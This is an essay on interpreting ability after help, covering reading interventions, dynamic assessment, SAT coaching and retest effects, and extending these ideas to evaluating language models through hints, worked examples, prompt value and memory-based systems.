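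Failure after help is good evidence of inability only if the help was suitable. Scanlon, Vellutino and colleagues (2005), in *Severe Reading Difficulties*, compared first-grade help that emphasized phonological skills with help that emphasized reading connected text. The first kind left fewer children resistant to treatment, so some of the children who failed with the second would probably have succeeded with the first. Extra help in kindergarten also reduced the number of resistant children, whichever kind they got in first grade.

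The child must also have received the help as planned. Recordings of tutoring sessions can show this much better than a survey in which teachers report on their own school. The help must also have lasted long enough. Ben gained one mark after a fifteen-minute lesson on number series, so he did not learn the method in that time, but this gives us little reason to think he couldn't learn it in a month.

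Even good help of the right length may fail for other reasons. A child who cannot hear the tutor, misses half the sessions or does not understand English well may learn nothing from lessons that would otherwise have worked. This is why the federal rule requires the team to consider other causes separately.

Success is easier to interpret than failure. If a child learns to read after mediocre teaching, the child was able to learn, and nobody needs to check how good the teaching was. Failure is evidence of inability only when all of these conditions hold, and a school can seldom be sure that they do.

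Where they do hold, the conclusion should still mention the help, just as a claim about a language model's ability should mention how that ability was elicited. It is defensible to say that a child "did not pass the 15th percentile after 75 half-hour sessions", but not that the child "cannot learn to read". By the end of second grade, the slowest group in Vellutino and colleagues' study could read, though they were most of a school year behind and understood written text about as well as an average child at the start of that grade.

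### Could a short dynamic test replace months of teaching?

Grigorenko (2009), in *Dynamic Assessment and Response to Intervention*, concludes that the two approaches belong to one family because both combine assessment and intervention in a single activity. Dynamic assessment is much older, so Grigorenko advises supporters of response to intervention (RTI) to study its frustrations as well as its accomplishments. *Dynamic Assessment and Its Implications for RTI Models* finds parallels in their basic assumptions. Both start from the view that conventional tests work badly for children with diverse educational and cultural backgrounds. Both focus more on the level a child could reach after adequate teaching than on the child's current level, and both expect the results to guide that teaching.

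The tiers also resemble a ladder of hints, because a pupil gets more help only after failing with less, and the amount needed is part of the result. But the last hint on a ladder usually gives the solution, so every child finishes the item. No tier can supply the ability to read, so a pupil can go through all of them and still fail. Some of the older field's difficulties carry over. A child's growth over six weekly reading checks is a kind of gain score, and luck can distort it in the same way.

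The largest practical difference is time. Critics call RTI a "wait-to-fail" approach because a child may spend months receiving help that is too weak before getting something better. In *The Construct and Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Young Children*, Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2011) hoped to forecast more quickly who would respond to reading instruction, using a dynamic decoding test given in the autumn of first grade. According to *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way*, researchers in the Netherlands gave children an artificial script to learn and used the results to predict how they would respond to a treatment for dyslexia.

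A forecast of this kind can save time only if it is accurate, and the evidence is mixed. Dynamic tests of decoding classify struggling readers fairly well, but the one that Fuchs and colleagues used added only about 1% to the prediction of later reading comprehension once many other measures were taken into account. A simple check can also predict better than a dynamic test. Among the 25 kindergartners in Caffrey's study, the starting level on weekly reading checks made the largest unique contribution to predicting each of the four reading and spelling outcomes in spring, while the dynamic test made a significant unique contribution to only two.

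Even an accurate forecast could not fully replace the months of teaching. A child who learns nothing from a twenty-minute test has had far too little help for a school to conclude inability. American schools would also need evidence of appropriate classroom instruction before finding a disability. The test is more useful for deciding what to try next. A school could send children who do badly on it straight to intensive tutoring, without a semester in small groups first. A child whose forecast was wrong would then get more tutoring than necessary. But if the school treats the forecast as a diagnosis and expects less of the child, it may never discover the error.

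## When does coaching raise the score but not the ability?

Coaching, which means preparing someone for a particular test, may raise a pupil's score more than the ability behind it. A school could then overestimate the pupil, whereas a school that overlooks bad teaching will underestimate its pupils. Much of the research on coaching concerns the SAT, an American college-entrance exam with a mathematics and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800.

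### Messick's three outcomes

*Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy* (Messick, 1981) distinguishes three things that coaching for a test might do. It might improve the ability that the test measures, so that the higher score is deserved. It might remove an obstacle, such as anxiety or an unfamiliar question format, that had kept the score too low. Or it might teach tricks for picking answers, so that the score becomes too high. Removing an obstacle makes the score more valid, meaning a better basis for conclusions about the student, and only the tricks make it less valid.

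A second test can help to distinguish the three. Suppose a student's mark on a multiple-choice algebra test rises from 50% to 65% after a course. Before and after the course, the student also solves similar problems with no options to choose from. These invented marks show what each outcome would look like:

| What the course did | Multiple choice, before and after | No options, before and after |
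|---|---|---|
| Taught algebra | 50%, then 65% | 50%, then 65% |
| Made the format familiar | 50%, then 65% | 65%, then 65% |
| Taught tricks | 50%, then 65% | 50%, then 50% |

The multiple-choice marks are the same in every row. The comparison works less well for anxiety, which would probably lower the first mark on both tests. A student who had only become calmer would then improve on both, and would look like one who had learned algebra.

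Messick thought that tricks had only an incidental effect on professionally made tests. The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* gives a less confident assessment. It describes a student whom a college would have wrongly rejected without coaching. It also describes one whom the college wrongly accepts because coaching raised the student's score. According to the essay, hardly anyone has studied how often each happens.

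### Items that are hard or easy for the wrong reason

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick divides construct-irrelevant variance into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a history test written in complicated English gives misleadingly low scores to pupils who know the history but read English poorly. Construct-irrelevant easiness lets some people succeed without the ability. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test may answer the questions from memory.

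Clues in the questions themselves are another source of easiness. Here is an item about a treaty that never existed:

What did the Treaty of Orvane give the town of Keld?

- A. A harbour and a weekly market
- B. A harbour and a yearly fair
- C. A mint and a weekly market
- D. A bridge and a law court

Nobody can know the answer, but an experienced test-taker would choose A. Writers of such questions often make wrong options by changing one part of the right one. Option A shares its harbour with B and its market with C, while each of the other options overlaps with at most one other.

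Psychologists call this skill test-wiseness. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use a test's features and format, or the situation in which one takes it, to get a high score (quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*). ITB Academic Tests' *What is test wiseness?* explains that if two people have equal ability, the one with more test-wiseness can score higher. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) presents two 24-item tests of the skill, with four items for each of six kinds of clue, including the overlap in the Orvane question. On average, 39 new medical students got about 65% right, so students can be good at this before anyone coaches them.

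Test-wiseness only partly fits Messick's third outcome. Knowing when to guess and how to divide one's time helps people exploit the test situation, but Messick counts both among the things that make a score more accurate. Reeve (2009), by contrast, uses "test familiarity" for any knowledge of a test that is irrelevant to the ability it measures. The disagreement matters less if everyone has the same knowledge. When half the candidates know that wrong answers carry no penalty and the other half leave blanks, the scores partly measure who knew the rule. Telling everyone the rule removes this difference.

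Psychologists can also disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but which the American mathematics teachers' association included in a broader ability called "mathematical power". A course on explaining one's reasoning would inflate scores if the test was meant to measure mathematical knowledge, but would improve the ability itself if the test was meant to measure mathematical power.

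### A truer score may predict less well

Removing an obstacle does not necessarily improve a test's predictions. Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2010) modelled the relations between test anxiety, ability and test scores, and showed that anxiety can increase a test's correlation with the outcome it is meant to predict. This could happen if students who panic in the test also panic in their later exams. A coach who calmed them only for the test would bring their scores closer to their ability but further from their exam marks.

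Messick makes a similar point about reading. If a history course requires a lot of reading, difficult English in the entrance test may help predict who will pass, even though it makes the test a worse measure of historical knowledge. A weaker correlation with grades after coaching is therefore not enough to show that the coach taught tricks. The same ambiguity applies to the results of the Swiss pupils whose scores became less closely related to their grades when an instructor sat beside them.

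### How much does SAT coaching add?

In the 1990s, two large coaching companies said their students gained more than 100 points on average on the combined SAT sections, according to *Study Claims SAT-Prep Programs Inconsequential* (Hoff, 1998). The statistician Derek Briggs told Education Week (2001) that "a gain is different from an effect", so such a figure can be accurate and still greatly exaggerate what a course does.

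Briggs's *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* shows how much scores can rise without a commercial course. It uses a national survey of American students that included 3,492 who had taken both the SAT and the PSAT, a preliminary version of the exam. Their scores rose by about 60 points on average from the PSAT to the SAT, and the 573 who had taken a commercial course gained about 30 points more than the others. A company could therefore have truthfully advertised an average gain of about 85 points, even though uncoached students gained about 55.

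Coaching explains only part of the remaining 30-point difference. Coached students came from wealthier families, spent more time on homework and used more books and private tutors. When Briggs controlled for these and other differences, the estimated effect fell to 15 points in mathematics and 6 in the verbal section. So roughly 55 of the 85 points would have come without a course, about ten came from differences between coached and uncoached students, and about 20 came from the coaching.

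Students' decisions to enrol can bias estimates of coaching's effect in other ways too. Coached students may already have been improving faster than others. *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, a research review that covers a government study of commercial courses, describes a reanalysis that allowed for such differences in growth. Students may also enrol because they did unusually badly on the PSAT. Some of them were just unlucky, and their scores would have risen without coaching through regression to the mean.

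Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect*, tried to deal with this by recording which students had done much worse on the PSAT than their other tests predicted. They then matched coached students with uncoached ones who had been about equally likely to enrol, judging by their background, school record and earlier scores. In this later group of students, the estimated effect of coaching was 11 to 15 points in mathematics and 6 to 9 in the verbal section, and only the mathematics effect was statistically significant. Matching can't account for anything the survey didn't record, such as a student's determination.

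Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, surveyed more than 4,000 people who took the exam in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended courses outside school. Hoff reports that the average effect was 18 points in mathematics and 8 in the verbal section. The SAT's sponsor had commissioned the research, and the coaching companies accused the researchers of bias. But Briggs, who had no connection with either side, later reviewed three national data sets and reached a similar estimate, an average of about 30 points for the two sections together (Education Week, 2011).

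Customers of a coaching company can't see what they would have scored without the course. This weakens one company spokesman's argument that customers would not spend so much time and money without seeing results. In Powers and Rock's data, 16% of coached students gained at least 100 points in mathematics, but so did 8% of uncoached students. Any coached student who gained that much would naturally credit the course. Of the coached students, 28% scored the same as before or lower.

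An average can also hide unusually good courses. *Redux*, from FairTest, an American group critical of standardized testing, describes a mathematics professor's course for 34 students, with 20 hours of classes and at least seven hours of individual tutoring. The students gained 78 points in mathematics on average, and 21 of them gained more than 80. They would probably have gained some of that without the course, but the students in Briggs's survey gained only about 33 points in mathematics between the PSAT and the SAT. The sample is small, and the professor was evaluating his own teaching. Still, nearly 30 hours of lessons may well have taught the students some mathematics, in which case part of the gain came from an improvement in ability.

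The size of an effect does not show which of Messick's outcomes produced it. Briggs found that mathematics coaching helped most among students who already did well in their mathematics courses. This suggests that they may have been learning or practising mathematics, because tricks for spotting answers should be most useful to people who cannot work the answers out. But coaching also helped students from wealthy families more, and they may have attended better courses.

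### What people learn by taking a test twice

People score higher the second time they take a test, even without a coach. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once, with 134,436 participants in all. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average, or about four points on an IQ scale. The gains were larger when people also received coaching and when the second test was identical to the first.

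*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test questions, cites meta-analyses that put the average gain from retaking a test at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate versions. The review also reports that alternate versions often produce almost the same gains as identical tests if their items have changed only on the surface, so remembering particular answers may not explain the difference.

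Someone who saw 1, 4, 9, 16 on the first test and remembers that the gaps grow by two can continue 101, 104, 109, 116 on the second. If the test is meant to measure how well people discover rules for themselves, the second score is too high.

*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* summarizes three causes of retest gains proposed by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad. The ability may have increased, irrelevant influences on the score may have weakened, or people may have acquired skills and strategies specific to the test. These causes are very close to Messick's three outcomes, although no one has coached the test-takers.

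*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis in which scores on many kinds of test rose until the third sitting and then seemed to level off. We would expect this if people were mostly getting used to the test, since there is only so much to get used to. But their ability may also have improved slightly and then stopped improving after a few sittings.

### Do the gains reach general ability?

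People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor these tests share general ability, or g. A test's g loading, usually between 0 and 1, describes how closely its scores are related to g. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) used these loadings to examine what improves when people retake tests or receive mediated learning, the kind of teaching Feuerstein developed.

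A meta-analysis of 64 retest studies, with 26,990 participants in total, used batteries of tests to correlate each test's g loading (how strongly its scores depend on general intelligence, or g) with its average gain on retesting. If retesting raised only g, the tests with the highest loadings should have shown the largest gains. Instead, they showed the smallest, with a correlation of −1.00 after corrections for statistical distortions.

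The data on mediated learning came from South Africans who took Raven's matrices before and after the teaching. The researchers compared the items within that one test. Items with higher g loadings tended to show smaller gains (r = −0.39), and the items became less closely related to g after the teaching. Low scorers also gained more than high scorers. The researchers concluded that the gains contained no g. They also considered g the main reason test scores predict performance elsewhere, which would explain why such gains do not carry over to other tests, school or work.

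The conclusion is stronger than the method allows, because a correlation ignores the average size of the gains. In this invented example, g rises by half a standard deviation, which raises each test by half its loading. People also get used to the less familiar tests:

| Test | g loading | Gain from higher g | Gain from familiarity | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
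| Verbal analogies | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Block designs | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Copying symbols | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The tests' loadings on general ability (g) correlate −1.00 with their total gains, even though g has improved a great deal. A researcher who saw only the loadings and total gains would wrongly conclude that g had not improved. A better analysis would first check that the tests relate to g in the same way on both occasions, then estimate the change in g separately from the changes specific to each test.

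Tests with high loadings may also differ from the others in how much an hour's practice can raise scores. Vocabulary tests usually load highly on g, and people learn few words by taking one. Copying symbols is an unfamiliar task that people do faster with practice. That difference alone could produce a strong negative correlation between g loadings and score gains.

Taking the same test twice is very unlikely to raise anyone's general ability much, and the retest result fits this. Mediated learning is the more interesting case, but the evidence there is weaker. Easy items have little room for improvement, and an item that almost everyone solves barely separates strong test-takers from weak ones, which tends to lower its loading. The larger gains among low scorers could partly be regression to the mean.

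*We Can Boost IQ*, a reanalysis of the psychologist Kvashchev's long training experiment, describes a possible case of coaching that raised ability as well as scores. The experiment included 28 tests, and the training had about the same effect on two broad abilities, reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge. According to the article, many recent training studies rely on a single test such as Raven's matrices, which makes it hard to tell whether the improvement is general. The mediated-learning data from South Africa have this weakness.

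A higher score may reflect a gain in ability even if general intelligence (g) has not improved. Ana's lesson on the gaps between numbers probably did nothing for her g, but if she can now solve number series that she could not solve before, she has learned something. A school that uses the test to find out whether pupils can do number series should accept the higher score, but one that uses it as an IQ test should not, because Ana's score now overstates how well she would do on other kinds of problem.

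### Giving everyone the same preparation first

A tester who cannot stop people from practising can try to give everyone enough practice. For example, pupils at one school might average 7 out of 10 on number series and pupils at another 4, when only the first school uses such puzzles in class. The tester explains the answer sheet, time limit and guessing rules to both schools in the same way, gives them the same practice items, and then sets a new test. If the averages are now 7 and 6.5, most of the original difference came from familiarity. If they are still 7 and 4, it probably came from something else. Researchers can give language models equal preparation for the same reason.

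If the practice items demonstrate how to compare the gaps between numbers, they teach the ability being tested. Very easy series, such as 2, 4, 6, show pupils what the task is without teaching much of the method. Giving every pupil the same amount of practice may not be enough, since those who have never seen a multiple-choice test have more to get used to. Scores level off after about three sittings, so a better rule may be to continue until more practice no longer raises them.

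Researchers at the Educational Testing Service studied this kind of preparation after the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, added an analytical section with unfamiliar question types. Powers and Swinton (1984) mailed practice materials to a random sample of candidates. About four hours of work with the materials raised scores by about 53 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Because the sample was random, motivation and family background can't easily explain the difference.

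In another experiment, Powers (1985) randomly assigned candidates to ten kinds of preparation for the same section. The more time a group spent on the materials, the more strongly its members' scores correlated with their undergraduate grades. Learning tricks would probably weaken that correlation, so this is unusually direct evidence that preparation can make a score more valid. But there were only ten groups, and the materials mainly explained the question types, so a course in beating the test might have had a different effect.

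The GRE's board nevertheless removed the two question types on which scores had improved most with practice. This was reasonable because candidates prepare on their own, and the board could not make them all use the practice materials, even if it sent everyone the same ones. An examiner in a psychologist's office or a classroom can go through the practice items with each person before the test.

To find out what a course adds, the tester can randomly assign half of the prepared pupils to take it and then give all of them a new test. The test can include some problems without answer options, in case the course taught tricks for multiple-choice questions.

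## What changes when the one being tested has frozen weights?

A pupil can take a test for the first time only once, either with coaching or without it, so researchers compare groups of pupils that they try to make alike. A language model with frozen weights can take the same test afresh under both conditions, because the test doesn't change its weights and nothing from one conversation remains when the tester starts a new one.

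Suppose Ana is stuck on the series 1, 4, 9, 16 and the examiner says "look at the gaps". The examiner can no longer find out whether she would have solved it with a vaguer hint, or with two more minutes and no hint. The hint also affects her later answers. Testing her alone first doesn't solve the problem, because the practice may affect how she responds to help.

A tester can give a frozen model the same series with no hints, with only the first hint, with only the fifth, or with all the hints in reverse order, and the model starts every attempt from the same state. Unlike Valsiner and van der Veer's young reader, it can therefore receive any number of different lessons without earlier ones affecting later ones.

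This works only if every attempt starts a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the earlier questions, hints and wrong answers remain in the prompt. By the tenth series in one conversation, a model is in much the same position as Ana was by her tenth.

Because a model starts afresh each time, any preparation also has to be in every prompt, and testers can overlook this when they compare models with people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe such a case in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences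 with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

### What repetition can and cannot measure

Most models choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The tester can therefore estimate a success rate by repeating the attempt. If a model succeeds at rates p₁ without a hint and p₂ with it, and the tester runs n independent trials of each, the standard error of the difference is:

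√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With success rates near one half and 100 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 7 percentage points, so an improvement from 46% to 56% could easily be luck. With 2,500 trials per condition, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which is more precise than any measurement of Ana's gain could be, and the same improvement would be far too large to be luck.

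More trials on each item do not make up for a shortage of items. Suppose the true effect of a kind of hint varies from one number series to another with a standard deviation of 20 points. A tester who uses 12 series will estimate the average effect across number series in general with a standard error of about 6 points, even after a million trials on each. Repeated trials also add little if the tester has turned off random sampling, because the model will then give nearly the same answer every time.

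Repetition also produces lucky successes. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will solve it at least once in 87% of batches of 100 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the model's probability of solving it exceeds a chosen minimum. Problems with a probability of practically zero are out of reach, and those in between are neither impossible for the model nor reliably within its ability.

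Regression to the mean can still mislead a tester who gives hints only after failures. If a model solves each of 100 problems half the time, it will fail about 50 on the first attempt and would solve about 25 of those on a second attempt without help. A tester who added a hint to the second attempt might credit the hint with all 25. The tester can check for this by running new unaided attempts on the same problems, which is easy with a model but nearly impossible with a child.

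### Nothing lasts after the prompt

A frozen model is easy to reset because it retains nothing from the test, but this also means that Vygotsky's prediction about children doesn't apply to it. He expected that what a child does with help today, the child will do alone tomorrow. A frozen model that solves nine number series with a hint today will do no better without the hint tomorrow than it did before the hint, unless somebody trains it in the meantime.

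In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) describes the zone of proximal development as interaction in which an adult trains a child to think like an adult. A conversation that leaves a model's weights unchanged cannot train the model in this sense, however well the model responds.

Retesting a frozen model without the help a week later, as an examiner might do with Ana, is also uninformative. The model returns to its unaided performance because the hint is no longer in its prompt, whether the hint explained an unfamiliar method or merely cleared up a misunderstanding about the task.

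Help can still build an ability for the length of a conversation. For example, a prompt that explains a newly invented cipher supplies information that the weights did not contain. Whether help reveals an ability or builds one therefore depends on how much of the success is due to the weights and how much to the prompt, which we can't tell from the unaided score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* makes the same point about training, that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before any help.

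### How much of the answer was in the hint?

The simplest hint to analyse is one that removes wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If a hint rules out two wrong options, it is right 50% of the time, even though it has shown no ability beyond following the hint.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures such contributions in bits. For a model that answers immediately, the formula is:

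value of the prompt = log₂(probability of the answer with the prompt / probability without it)

For the guesser, this is log₂(0.50/0.25), or one bit. Each further bit means another doubling of the probability.

A guesser also provides a baseline for judging other models. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions. It might be able to answer 20% of them and guess on the rest, since 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%. If a hint removes two wrong options, the model's guesses succeed half the time, and its score should rise to 20% + 80% × 0.50 = 60% even if the hint helps in no other way. If the model scores 70%, the extra 10 points need another explanation. Perhaps the hint made the question clearer or completed the model's partial knowledge.

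Suppose the answer to a four-option question is A, and a model with partial knowledge can rule out D but has to guess among A, B and C, so it scores 33%. A hint that removes B and C raises its score to 100%, because the model already rejects D. A guesser with the same hint would score only 50%. The score of 100% depends on both the hint and the weights, and there is no way to calculate what fraction of the credit belongs to each, just as there is no way to calculate how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

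The formula also needs changing for models that reason in writing before they answer. A good hint may leave the final success rate the same but let the model reach the answer with less reasoning. Pass therefore counts computation as well as probability. A prompt is worth one bit if it doubles the probability of the answer, halves the computation needed, or has an equivalent combined effect. A three-bit prompt would typically reduce the computation needed to produce the answer to an eighth.

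To test this, Pass gave a small reasoning model 12 school mathematics problems, each 64 times with the first step of a correct solution and 64 times without it. In one problem, a lake has 300 birds on the first day, twice as many on the second and 200 fewer than that on the third, and the model must find the total. The first step is to work out that there were 600 birds on the second day.

In six of the 12 problems, the correct step helped whether Pass looked at the easier, typical or harder runs. In the other six, its effects were harmful, negligible or mixed. In five of the six problems where it helped, the step made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately, and helped only once the model had reasoned further.

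Pass then compared two rates for counting the model's reasoning against it, one much lower than the other. In several of the problems where the step had helped, its value almost disappeared at the lower rate. This suggests that the model could have reached the same point by reasoning for longer, so the step mainly shortened its reasoning. In others the advantage remained, which fits better with the step having led the model to a line of reasoning it would not usually have followed. The experiment is too small to show how often each happens, but it illustrates why it is useful to ask whether the model could have produced a given hint itself.

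The number of bits doesn't show whether a prompt taught a method or gave away the answer. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a certain number, a prompt that states the number can be worth about ten bits. Pass notes that a prompt can even get a very high value by supplying a random string.

Prompts can supply answers in less obvious ways. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, from 2021, used an algorithm to search for prompts that would draw facts out of a language model. The search relied on training data, so the prompts could encode information from those data. If a quarter of the correct answers in a set are "London", for example, a model prompted to always answer "London" will get a quarter of them right, whatever facts its weights contain.

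Help at the other extreme contains no information about the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can process a question internally for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the answer after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The extra rounds added no information about lamps, so the improvement came from the weights. It resembles the improvement in children who talked aloud while solving Raven's matrices. On a test of quick answers, though, extra rounds would inflate the score.

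### Recognizing a task or learning one

Worked examples are harder to classify than hints because they can help in two ways. For instance, a prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. The model may use the examples to identify the task, which is to judge reviews and answer with one of those two words. Researchers call this task recognition. The model may also learn from the examples which kinds of text go with which label, which is called task learning.

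Early experiments changed the labels on a prompt's examples to test whether models learn from the examples or only use them to recognize a task they already know. Min and colleagues in 2022, and Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues in 2023, replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, such as "0" for "negative", or scrambled which label went with which text. Models still got a fair number of answers right. Examples with scrambled labels cannot teach the right pairing, so any benefit from them has to come from something else, such as showing what the task is. With arbitrary labels, the model has to learn the pairing from the prompt. Even then, it may already have been able to tell negative reviews from positive ones and only learned that "0" means "negative", which is much easier than learning to tell them apart.

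In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two processes in several language models' attention heads, the parts of a network that control which earlier words influence the next one. One set of heads drew mainly on the labels in the examples, and another mainly on the new question. The researchers then disabled the top 3% of each kind while the models worked on seven sets of classification problems.

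Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that used one of the labels in the prompt fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The models still chose from the labels in the prompt, but almost at random. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no pairing to learn, disabling the learning heads made hardly any difference.

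In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues recorded the output of the recognition heads while a model processed prompts with examples, then added it to the network's processing of a question without examples. Accuracy rose to about the level reached with examples. For these tasks, then, the model without examples mostly lacked information about which answers it was meant to choose from. A model that responds "great film" instead of "positive" gets no credit even if it has judged the review correctly, which is a clear case of construct-irrelevant difficulty.

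Recognition may matter less when there is no short list of labels. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, adding the learning heads' output improved the result more than adding the recognition heads' output. All these tasks were also fairly ordinary, and models may depend more on task learning when a task is new to them.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* offers a simplified picture of recognition in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the networks it studied, one part summarized each sequence, and sequences from different training tasks produced separate clusters of summaries. A later part used the summary to infer which of those tasks the sequence came from. In a network that works this way, an example helps identify a task already learned in training but teaches nothing new.

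A tester without access to a model's internals can still adapt the older method. Suppose a model correctly continues 40% of number series with no examples, 75% after three examples with wrong answers, and 90% after three with right answers. The wrong answers could not have taught the method, so showing the model what the task is accounts for at least 35 points, and perhaps more, because wrong answers can also mislead the model. Correct answers account for at most the other 15. A tester would need three groups of pupils for this comparison, but can give one frozen model the same series under all three conditions.

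### Is success under some prompt enough for ability?

Harding and Sharadin, who define a model's ability as reliable success under some conditions when it "tries", interpret examples in a similar way. Worked examples can get the model to try one task instead of another. Asking it to reason step by step, by contrast, raises its chance of succeeding at the task it is already trying to do.

An evaluator can test what a model with frozen weights is able to do by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. Reliability matters because even a program that picked every word at random would occasionally produce a correct proof.

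Discarding non-attempts avoids calling a model incapable just because it refused to answer, but it can also hide failures. If a model attempts only 10 of 100 problems and solves nine, its success rate is 90% by this method and 9% by the usual one. The 10 it attempted may have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators should be wary when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

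The procedure allows each model its own best prompt, so a model could score well because its prompt contains the answers. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model repeating such answers is not attempting the task. To detect this, they change the question in ways that should alter the answer and in ways that should not. This works for a prompt that dictates the number 57, but it would miss a prompt that lists the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. With that list, the model's output changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign, so the model passes the test for addition by looking up the sums.

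The tester can check for copying by changing the list so that it gives 61 for 23 + 34. If the model now outputs 61, it was copying. This test is in the spirit of their proposal, but the tester has to think of copying as a possible explanation first. The same kind of change means something different when the help is a lesson. If the tester alters the rule of an invented cipher and the model decodes by the altered rule, the model depends on the prompt but is doing much more than copying, which the tester can show only by using new messages.

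Harding and Sharadin consider a harder case, in which training works so well that a model never produces hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest an amendment that counts only actions practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of performing. This gives a more sensible result but makes ability a matter of degree, since there is no obvious probability at which an action becomes available.

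They also concede that behavioural tests have limits. In translation, almost any change to the text changes the task, so it is hard to find alterations that should leave the answer unchanged. Evidence from outputs can also always fit more than one explanation of what a model is doing, so they think evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* defines ability more strictly than Harding and Sharadin do, based on average performance over a range of questions and prompts. A model that succeeds 95% of the time with one prompt and 5% of the time with each of 19 others averages 9.5%. It would have the ability by Harding and Sharadin's definition but probably not by the stricter one. The stricter definition is more useful for predicting what ordinary users will get, and Harding and Sharadin's for predicting what a determined user could get.

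*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By this definition, a model that can decode a new cipher after reading its rules already had a latent ability to decode it. It seems more accurate to say that the model had a latent ability to follow rules of that kind, and that the prompt supplied the rules.

### When the system keeps what it was taught

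Many systems built on language models no longer start from scratch each time they are used. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how retrieval has developed from only looking up documents for a single question into long-term memory that systems can write to as well as read. Other systems build libraries of skills that they have worked out and can reuse. The survey's test for learning during use is whether the change persists. Longer reasoning may improve one answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged.

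Suppose a system with a memory file gets the hint about gaps, solves nine series and saves the note "Write down the differences between neighbours." The next day it solves nine without a hint, though its weights have not changed. If the tester deletes the note, the score returns to four, so Vygotsky's prediction has come true of the system but not of the model inside it.

The tester has to decide what is being tested. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a component as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. If every user's system has a memory file, the file could count as part of the system, but its contents differ between users, so a report should state what the file contained.

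A model can also adjust some of its weights while it is in use, which is called test-time training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes updating one existing component in each of the network's processing blocks as new text comes in. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* describes a small set of "fast weights" that the model rewrites using the prompt before it begins to answer, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

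Fast weights need not produce lasting learning. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, they are a memory for one text, and the main weights do not change during the test. If the system clears the fast weights before the next text, a hint has no more lasting effect than it would in an ordinary prompt.

Other methods aim at lasting change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes systems with a periodic "sleep" phase, which transfers experience from the prompt into long-term weights. This is the nearest counterpart to a child learning to do alone what previously required help. It also brings back the problem that any hint may affect performance on later items.

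The difficulty is less serious than with a child, however, because a tester with full access to the system can save a copy before the test and restore it afterwards:

| Where a hint leaves its effect | Does the effect reach later items? | How the tester can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A child's memory | Often | There is no way |
| The prompt | Only in the same conversation | Start a new conversation |
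| A memory file or skill library | Yes, when the system consults it | Restore the earlier file |
| Fast weights for one text | Not if the system clears them | Clear them |
| Long-term weights | Yes | Reload the saved weights |

Saved copies also allow an experiment that Vygotsky could not have run. The tester makes two identical copies of a system that learns during use, gives both the same problems, and gives hints to only one. After the sleep phase, both take a new test without help. Any difference beyond chance must come from the hints, because the copies started out identical. A third copy could have a different teacher.

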